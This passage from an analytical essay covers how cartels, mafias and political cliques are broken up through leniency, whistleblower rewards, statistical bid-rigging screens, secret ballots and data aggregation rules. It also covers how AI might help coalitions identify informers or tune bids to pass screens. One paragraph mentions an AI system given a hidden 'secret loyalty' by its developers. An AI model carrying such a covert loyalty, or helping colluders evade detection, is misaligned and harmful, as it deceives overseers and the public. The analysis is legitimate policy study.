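There is less evidence that real cartels use leniency this way. *Strategic leniency* examined 42 Commission cases from 2010 to 2018 and found some signs that firms reported to punish a cheat or to leave a cartel, but called this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, show in a model that firms colluding on several products might set up a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product, so they can confess to it and protect the rest. Spagnolo and Marvão,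 in *Cartels and Leniency*, point out that authorities could misuse leniency too, by granting so many reductions in penalties that they win more convictions but deter fewer cartels.

### Groups that kill informers

A promise of immunity is worth little to a member whose partners will kill him for accepting it. In a trial that began in 1969, an Italian court acquitted all 64 people accused over a mafia war in Corleone, Sicily. No mafia member had testified, and few other people would risk their lives to do so. In December 1987, a court in Palermo convicted 360 of 474 defendants, largely on the evidence of two mafia members, Tommaso Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno. In return, Buscetta received a new identity in the United States.

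Italy made this kind of bargain a general policy in 1991. It offered shorter sentences to mafia members who gave prosecutors useful information, raised penalties for those who didn't, and set up a protection programme. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than a thousand members have since cooperated.

They measured the effect mainly through murders, because the police learn of nearly all of them. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991 and fell to 119 by 2007. Relative to other intentional murders, they dropped from about half as many to about a fifth. The four provinces with the most mafia murders followed similar paths, so the end of one gang war is unlikely to explain the fall. Bank robberies, which usually have nothing to do with the mafia, kept rising through the 1990s.

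Before the law, the ratio of prosecutions to police-reported crimes was lower for mafia association than for other criminal associations. Afterwards, it rose to about two for mafia association and stayed near one for the others. The ratio can exceed one because informers can reveal crimes that the police never reported.

But other things changed besides the law. In 1992 the mafia murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the two judges who had worked with Buscetta, and the government sent troops to Sicily and imposed harsher prison conditions on mafia bosses. Mafia groups may also have decided to kill less to attract less attention. Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that prosecutors may have received more resources at the same time, and that they lack the local data from before 1991 needed for a stricter test. The law probably helped reduce murders, but nobody can say by how much.

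The programme worked worst against the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, which recruits through family ties. Of the 833 people under protection at the end of 2008, only 95 were former 'Ndrangheta members. Across all groups, members rarely came forward before they were under investigation, and many of the top bosses never did. Leniency could also have made recruiting cheaper for bosses, because a new member who expects a lighter sentence will accept lower pay.

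AI that identified informers would affect cartels and mafias differently. If a cartel's software showed that one firm's lawyers were preparing a report, the other firms would have a reason to report first, and the cartel might end sooner. A mafia or a junta could kill or arrest the informer before anyone acted on the information. AI could also make it harder to protect witnesses afterwards. Software that matches faces across online photographs might find someone like Buscetta even if his old partners didn't know which country to search.

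### Hiding the report among other inspections

A coalition may not need AI to find the informer if the authority's response reveals the informer. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an authority that relies on tips it can't verify. If the authority intervenes only after a tip, every intervention shows that somebody talked. A boss can then threaten to punish the likely informer after any intervention. While the threat works, nobody talks, the authority never intervenes, and the boss never has to punish anyone.

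The authority can weaken the threat by sometimes ignoring a tip and sometimes intervening without one. In an invented example, an authority suspects 1,000 cartels, each with one employee who knows enough to expose it. In one year, 50 of these employees send a tip.

| Authority's policy | Inspections after a tip | Inspections without a tip | Chance that an inspected cartel had an informer |
|---|---|---|---|
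| Inspect after every tip and never otherwise | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Inspect after 80% of tips and in 10% of other cases | 40 | 95 | 30% |

Under the second policy, a cartel that punishes the employee after every inspection will punish more than two loyal employees for each informer. Sending a tip also adds less to an employee's risk, because it raises the chance of an inspection from 10 to 80 per cent, rather than from zero to 100 per cent as before. If an employee would lose 100 from the punishment and values sending the tip at 80, the expected extra loss falls from 100 to 70, and the tip becomes worthwhile.

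The cartel could raise the punishment to 115, which would bring the extra loss back above 80. But it would then have to impose it on loyal employees in one year out of ten, or show that the threat was empty. The policy also has drawbacks for the authority, which ignores ten true tips and carries out 95 inspections that no tip supports.

This protection depends on cartels having no better way to find informers. Suppose they use software that reads employees' messages and flags 60 per cent of informers but only 6 per cent of loyal employees. Among the 135 inspected cartels, it would flag 24 informers and about six loyal employees. The cartels could punish only those flagged and be right four times out of five. Random inspections also can't protect an informer who has to testify in court, as Buscetta did.

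### Screening for cartels

Statistical screens let an authority choose whom to inspect without waiting for a tip. They flag patterns in prices or bids that competition rarely produces, such as losing bids bunched well above the winning one. They also make leniency more effective. In the first example in this section, a rise in the chance of discovery from 10 to 30 per cent would cut the value of staying in the cartel from 25 to 15, while reporting would still be worth 27.

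One well-documented cartel would have passed many of these tests. Nearly all the road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged virtually every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. They had a written agreement of 13 articles and met every week. The members controlled most of the local supply of asphalt and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45 per cent.

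Imhof and colleagues applied two standard tests to pairs of firms. The first removes the part of each firm's bid explained by costs, such as the distance to the site, and checks whether the remainders are correlated, which they shouldn't be in a competitive auction. The second checks whether the two firms respond to costs in the same way, as competitors should.

| Test | Pairs flagged during the cartel | Pairs flagged after it ended |
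|---|---|---|
| Unexplained parts of bids move together | 17 of 103 | 4 of 47 |
| Firms respond differently to costs | 34 of 103 | 14 of 26 |

The first test missed 83 per cent of the colluding pairs and the second missed 67 per cent, and 42 per cent passed both. The second test flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel ended than during it, although the later sample is small.

The cartel did so well on the tests because it gave contracts mainly to firms that were close to the site and had little other work. Every firm calculated a genuine bid before the meeting, and the losers then raised theirs as far as necessary. The bids kept the order they would have had under competition, though at higher prices. Imhof and colleagues describe this as deliberate mimicry. But giving each job to the firm with the lowest costs also increases a cartel's profit, so the members may have passed the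 tests partly by accident. Comparing bids with the canton's own cost estimates wouldn't have exposed them either, because its engineers had come to treat cartel prices as normal.

Newer screens use machine learning, training a program on past tenders that investigators know were rigged or honest. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) deals with rings that include only some of the bidders. Honest bids can hide the pattern of the rigged ones, so the program examines every group of three or four bids within a tender.

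Even a good screen makes many mistakes on single tenders. Suppose it flags 85 per cent of rigged tenders and 15 per cent of honest ones, and 100 tenders out of 1,000 are rigged. It will flag 85 rigged tenders and 135 honest ones. Checking the same firms over 20 tenders helps a great deal, provided the screen's mistakes are independent, since it should flag about 17 if the firms are colluding and three if they aren't. But if a cartel arranges its bids as the Ticino builders did, the screen may miss all 20.

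AI could make this kind of disguise easier. A ring could run its planned bids through a published screen and adjust them until they passed. The authority could keep its methods secret and change them often, but it would have few confirmed cases to show what the new disguises looked like.

The prospect of fines seems to have done more to end the builders' cartel in Ticino than a screen would have. Swiss law began to allow fines for cartels in April 2005, after a year's grace period, and the builders stopped colluding just before then, avoiding fines of up to 30 million francs. The Swiss competition authority made fighting bid rigging a priority in 2008 and began to develop its own detection methods, but it still needs reasonable grounds to open an investigation. Imhof and colleagues conclude that no authority should rely on a single type of screen.

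### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Employees often have less to gain from reporting than firms do. They may lose their careers and friends, and immunity doesn't help someone who has committed no crime. In 2002 South Korea began paying people who reported cartels up to about 20,000 US dollars, and got no reports. After it raised the maximum to about 100,000 dollars in late 2003, it got five in a year and a half. The American False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government, gives whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. In 2003 the government recovered about 1.5 billion dollars under the act, and whistleblowers received about 350 million.

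In 2023, US authorities told the OECD that they wanted to encourage whistleblowers in order to threaten the cohesion of cartels. American law had protected employees from retaliation for reporting criminal cartels since 2020, but it didn't pay them. In July 2025, the Justice Department and the US Postal Service began offering whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of any criminal fine of at least $1 million. The scheme covers only crimes that affect the Postal Service in some way.

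Rewards may matter more now because leniency applications fell sharply in many countries after about 2015. As with Miller's data, the decline could mean that fewer cartels existed or that fewer members were willing to confess. In Europe, confessing probably became less attractive as victims gained stronger rights to sue cartel members for damages, because immunity from fines doesn't protect members from those claims.

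Staff at AI companies could be the first to notice a secret loyalty or an agreement among developers against the public. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids the largest developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who found a secret loyalty while doing other work might have to rely on the state's general protection for reporting illegal acts, but inserting such a loyalty may not be illegal. The law also offers no reward, although these employees could lose far more in salary and shares than most whistleblowers.

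### When the coalition controls the prosecutor

All these schemes need an official who will act on a report and won't tell the people it accuses. In the model by Acconcia and colleagues, a mafia member gains nothing by cooperating with a corrupt official, so the state has to offer larger rewards where corruption is common. Those rewards work less well if corrupt officials also help the mafia find informers. Suppose an informer has to trust a police officer, a prosecutor and a protection officer, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of working for the mafia. The chance that at least one does is 27 per cent.

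When a ruling clique appoints the prosecutor, anyone who reports the clique is reporting to it. A larger reward won't help, because the clique decides whether to pay it. Screens fail too, because the clique also decides whether anyone acts on the results. The ruler can also use leniency to protect himself by promising to spare the first plotter who confesses. Each plotter then has to fear that another will confess first, just as cartel members do, and the ruler learns about the plot without watching anyone.

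A member who wants to expose the clique needs a prosecutor the clique doesn't control, usually one in another country. Buscetta's testimony helped convict mafia members in New York as well as in Italy. But a foreign court can seldom arrest ministers who stay in their own country, and an informer who flees abroad may leave relatives within the ruler's reach.

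## Keeping members' conduct hidden from the coalition

Leniency and screening give outsiders more information about a coalition. The opposite remedy is to hide members' conduct from the coalition, so that it no longer knows whom to reward or punish. The secret ballot is the best-known example.

### Votes that landlords could check

Until 1958, Chilean parties printed their own ballot papers, and anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist one, so landlords could find out fairly easily how their workers voted. German parties also printed their own ballots in the nineteenth century. In France, which had no effective secret ballot until 1913, officials could often recognise a vote by the colour, size or thickness of the paper.

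*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why landlords could control votes so cheaply. A landlord who can't see how hard people work may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they fear losing the job. The landlord can use the same fear to control their votes. Suppose a job is worth 100 more to a worker than their next best option, and the worker values a free vote at 10. If the landlord dismisses anyone who votes for the left, the worker will vote for the right. Once the landlord can't see the vote, the worker can safely ignore the threat.

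The *inquilinos* Baland and Robinson studied were workers who lived permanently on large estates. They were not really partners in the landowners' coalition, but the right-wing parties needed their votes, much as a dictator needs soldiers. In the debate on reform, a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that secret voting would double his party's nine seats and leave the Conservatives with two or three.

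A law of May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right's share of the vote fell by 16 percentage points in municipalities with relatively few inquilinos and by 30 points in those with many. In 1957, its share was about 6 points higher where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 points higher. By 1965 that connection had disappeared.

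Other things changed in those eight years. The Christian Democrats, founded in 1957, became popular with rural voters in the 1960s and might have won over the inquilinos even under the old ballot. The estimates also weaken, and some lose statistical significance, when the model includes a separate trend for each province. Land prices around the date of the law provide a check over a shorter period. A later study by Baland and Robinson, quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, found that land lost about 26 per cent of its value in areas where inquilinos predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying for the votes that came with the land.

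### How vote buyers adapted

A secret ballot hides how people vote, but not whether they vote. The political scientist Gary Cox and the historian Morgan Kousser read old newspapers from rural New York and found that reports of parties paying their opponents' supporters to stay home became more common after the state adopted the secret ballot in 1890. Paying people to stay home works only if the party already knows whom they support.

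Buyers can also use the published count to estimate how people voted. Suppose a broker pays 20 people at a polling station to vote for a candidate, but half of them secretly vote for the rival, so the candidate gets ten fewer votes than the broker paid for. Each of the other voters there has a 40 per cent chance of supporting the candidate.

| Voters at the station | Typical chance variation in the candidate's votes | Size of the ten-vote shortfall relative to that variation |
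|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 3.7 times |
| 800 | 13.7 | 0.7 times |

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall at the small station, but the broker would probably not notice the shortfall at the large one. Even at the small station, the broker can't tell which of the 20 cheated, but can refuse to pay any of them next time.

*Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation* (Rueda 2017) found that vote buying in Colombia was more common where polling stations were smaller. Small stations might be in places where people sell votes anyway, so Rueda used the official limit on the number of voters per station. If the limit were 800, a town with 800 voters would have one station and a town with 801 would have two stations of about 400 each, although the towns would otherwise be much alike.

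Parties use the same figures to check on their own workers. *Parties, Brokers and Voter Mobilization* (Larreguy, Marshall and Querubín, 2015) studies Mexican brokers, whom parties pay to get supporters to the polls and who may do little for the money. Some precincts had more polling stations for reasons unrelated to local politics, and the extra stations gave parties more detailed information about their brokers' work. Turnout was higher in those precincts, and two of the main parties won more votes there.

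Publishing results only for large areas would keep brokers from seeing how smaller areas voted, but it would also make the count easier for officials to falsify. A government that publishes only a national total can falsify the result by changing one number. *Do More Disaggregated Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?* (Rueda, Grossman and Ge, 2025) uses data on 123 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2020. When a country began publishing much more detailed results, experts' ratings of irregularities in its voting and counting fell by 56 per cent of the average level. This correlation may not be causal, since honest governments may be more willing to publish details.

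They found no sign that governments turned to vote buying instead. This is a little surprising after the Colombian result, although expert ratings of whole countries could easily miss such a change. A reasonable compromise would be to publish every polling station's results but ensure that each station has several hundred voters.

Phone cameras now let a vote buyer demand a photograph of the marked ballot. Estonia's online voting system lets people vote again and counts only the last vote, so a buyer who watches someone vote can't be sure that the vote will count.

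### What competitors may learn about each other

Competition authorities worry most about recent figures for individual firms, such as one firm's sales last week, because rivals can use them to detect a broken agreement in time to respond. Last year's total for the whole industry doesn't identify the firm, and any response would come late.

In the 1990s, American authorities issued antitrust guidelines for health care that firms in other industries also relied on. The authorities would not normally challenge an exchange of price information if a third party ran it, the figures were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five firms, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data. The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in 2023, partly because new software can make old data more valuable to competitors.

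The Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, is much stricter. A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The *Proposed Final Judgment* (Department of Justice, 2025) sets different rules for training RealPage's models and for using them. With narrow exceptions, the software can't use other landlords' private figures when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on those figures only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases, and the models can't learn about differences between areas smaller than a state.

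RealPage also can't discourage landlords from rejecting its recommendations, and it can't host meetings where landlords discuss pricing strategy. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a court approved the settlements in October.

In May 2026 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Agri Stats, which compares meat processors' figures. Duane Morris, a law firm, says the settlement would bar Agri Stats from ranking companies or showing how many contributed to a figure.

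| | RealPage | Agri Stats (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| What users may see of rivals' private figures | Nothing, however old or aggregated | Aggregates and quartiles, but no production, cost or labour figures for one company or plant |
| Age of the figures | At least 12 months, for training models only | Limits on how recent they can be |
| Access for buyers | Not required | Most reports on sale to any interested American buyer |

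The RealPage settlement hides landlords' private figures from their competitors, while the Agri Stats proposal would let buyers see more of what the processors see. Buyers gain only if they use the reports to find cheaper sellers, as happened with supermarket prices in Israel but not with concrete in Denmark. The American Economic Liberties Project wanted the Justice Department to shut down Agri Stats' business, and its *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) calls the deal "a slap on the wrist".

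Two state laws from October 2025 apply whether the data are public or private. New York forbids landlords to set rents using software that collects data from several landlords and uses it to recommend rents. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing another firm into adopting prices such an algorithm recommends. Covering public data matters because German petrol stations raised their margins using public prices.

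### What software can recover from blurred figures

AI could weaken these restrictions if it could infer individual firms' conduct from totals. Suppose five firms each sell about 100 tonnes a month, give or take 5, and see only their combined sales. Each firm can subtract its own sales to get the total for the other four, which varies by about 10 tonnes. If one of those four secretly sells an extra 15 tonnes a month to new customers, a single month's total is weak evidence of it, but over a year the average excess would be about five times the variation expected by chance.

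A firm with a spreadsheet could therefore tell that somebody was cheating. But no AI could identify the cheat from the totals alone, because they would be the same whichever firm had cheated. It would need other evidence, such as satellite pictures of loading yards, customs records or customers' social media posts. The total would show the size of the breach, and the other evidence would suggest which firm was responsible. AI is likely to undermine aggregation most by combining such evidence.

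Some statistics reveal individual firms' data even without AI. If a report gives the quartiles for five plants, one common method makes them the exact figures for the second-, third- and fourth-ranked plants. If one report gives the total for all five firms and another gives the total for only the four that export, subtraction reveals the fifth firm's figure. Hiding the number of contributors makes both inferences harder. Authorities could use AI themselves to search for combinations of reports that reveal a firm's data.

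Delay protects firms differently, by hiding recent price cuts. Software can predict this month's sales from last year's figures, but it can't observe a price cut made after those figures end. Old figures can still expose old cheating. In the earlier example, a cartel could hold together with up to eight members when discovery took a year, so a year's delay would do much more to break up a large cartel than one with three or four members.

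### Large orders placed in secret

Buyers can also help a cartel member hide a price cut. Stigler expected secret cuts to go to a few large buyers, so a buyer could make cheating more tempting by combining many small orders into one large contract and promising to keep the price secret.

Suppose each member earns 1 a month from the cartel, and the monthly discount factor is 0.99. A member would lose 99 in discounted future profits if the cartel collapsed. If the others have a 50 per cent chance of tracing a secret order, the expected loss is about 50, so an order that brings an extra profit of 60 is worth accepting. If AI raised the chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss would be about 89, and the buyer would have to offer an order about one and a half times as large.

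A large order can add storage costs and make the buyer dependent on one supplier, and small buyers would have to join a purchasing group to order that much. Governments would also find it hard to hide prices, because they usually publish winning bids to show that they haven't favoured anyone. In Kumatori, the ring could tell whether a member had cheated as soon as the bids were opened. A town could wait a year before publishing the price, but the delay would also hide a corrupt contract.

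### Inspectors whose price nobody knows

A bribe creates a coalition of two, and the person offering it needs to know roughly how much the other will accept. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows how an employer could keep that amount secret.

In an example based on their model, a firm gains 50 by breaking the law but loses 100 if an inspector reports it. An inspector can destroy the evidence in return for a bribe, but the employer discovers this half the time and dismisses the inspector. If every inspector receives a bonus of 100 on top of what they could earn elsewhere, none will risk dismissal for a bribe below 50, and a bribe of 50 would use up the firm's entire gain.

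Now suppose that half the inspectors receive the bonus, and the firm can't tell which ones. A bribe of slightly over 50 would persuade any inspector but leave the firm with no profit. A tiny bribe would persuade only the inspectors without a bonus, so the firm would face the penalty of 100 half the time, which on average also wipes out its gain. Breaking the law is still unprofitable, and the employer spends half as much on bonuses to deter it.

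| Inspectors' bonus | Average cost per inspector |
|---|---|
| 100 for everyone | 100 |
| 100 or nothing, at random and in secret | 50 |
| Best secret mixture of amounts | 31 |

Ortner and Chassang support this with proofs but have no field data. Their closest real example is a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors couldn't tell which inspectors would refuse a bribe, which illustrates the idea, but the example doesn't measure how much corruption fell.

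The savings also depend on how much firms already know about inspectors. Inspectors differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and firms can't see this either. Secret bonuses then sometimes do more harm than good. For example, if most inspectors are very reluctant to take bribes, taking the bonus away from half of them may only make some of them cheaper to bribe.

An employer could test whether a change in pay would reduce crime by trying secret bonuses on a few inspectors. Ortner and Chassang prove that, under their assumptions, a small change in pay reduces crime if it would lead inspectors to report more crime before firms adjust their behaviour. More reports are a good sign here because they mean inspectors are refusing more bribes.

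AI might guess an inspector's pay from spending or job history. Ortner and Chassang suggest that the employer instead vary how often it secretly rechecks each inspector's work, partly because unequal pay may seem unfair. That would be harder for AI to guess than pay. Inspectors can't easily reveal it by talking, because those with little to lose would claim to have a lot to lose to get a larger bribe.

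### Hiding subordinates from their leader

A leader's allies can use a secret vote to find out how many of them are unhappy without revealing which ones. In June 2022, 148 of the 359 Conservative members of the British Parliament voted in a secret ballot to remove Prime Minister Boris Johnson as their leader. He survived the vote, but every member now knew how many others opposed him. In July, after dozens of ministers and aides had openly resigned, he agreed to step down.

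Secret voting gives less protection in a small group whose leader can read its messages. Suppose three of a dictator's 12 ministers vote against him, and his software flags 80 per cent of opponents and 10 per cent of loyal ministers. On average it will flag 2.4 opponents and 0.9 loyal ministers, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged will be opponents. He could also dismiss all 12 ministers without identifying who voted against him.

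Ministers, soldiers and officials therefore need private communication as well as private votes. Encrypted messages would let officers ask each other whether an order was lawful before deciding whether to obey it. An independent body could hold soldiers' location data and personnel files, release them only with a court's approval, and record every request. Commanders could still see averages for units large enough that individuals couldn't be identified.

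These protections have to exist before a leader becomes strong enough to abolish them, because a dictator can ban encryption or order officers to unlock their phones. Encryption helps officers resist unlawful orders, but it would also help them plan a coup. Democracies might reduce that risk by letting courts authorise searches of particular suspects while denying the leader access to everyone's messages.

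### When the public should be able to see

Hiding members' conduct from their leader can also hide it from everyone else. An official who uses disappearing messages may be concealing a bribe, and voters can't judge a legislator whose votes they never see. This is less of a problem with cartels, because customers usually lose nothing when competitors can't see each other's private figures. But publishing the figures may be better when customers would use them to find a cheaper seller.

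Secrecy for officials should depend on whether they are using power over the public or restraining someone above them. Awarding a contract, ordering an arrest and voting on a law all use public power, so the public should normally be able to know who did what. Refusing an unlawful order, reporting a crime and choosing a party leader can restrain a leader, so the leader shouldn't be able to find out who did what. Auditors and courts could still examine the records hidden from the leader, and archives could open them to everyone after the leader leaves office.

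For some acts, there are reasons for both secrecy and disclosure. A legislator who votes on whether to remove a president is restraining a leader, but is also making a decision that voters deserve to judge. The vote should be public if the worst the president can do in return is support a rival candidate at the next election. But if the legislator could go to prison for it, probably only a secret vote would be honest.
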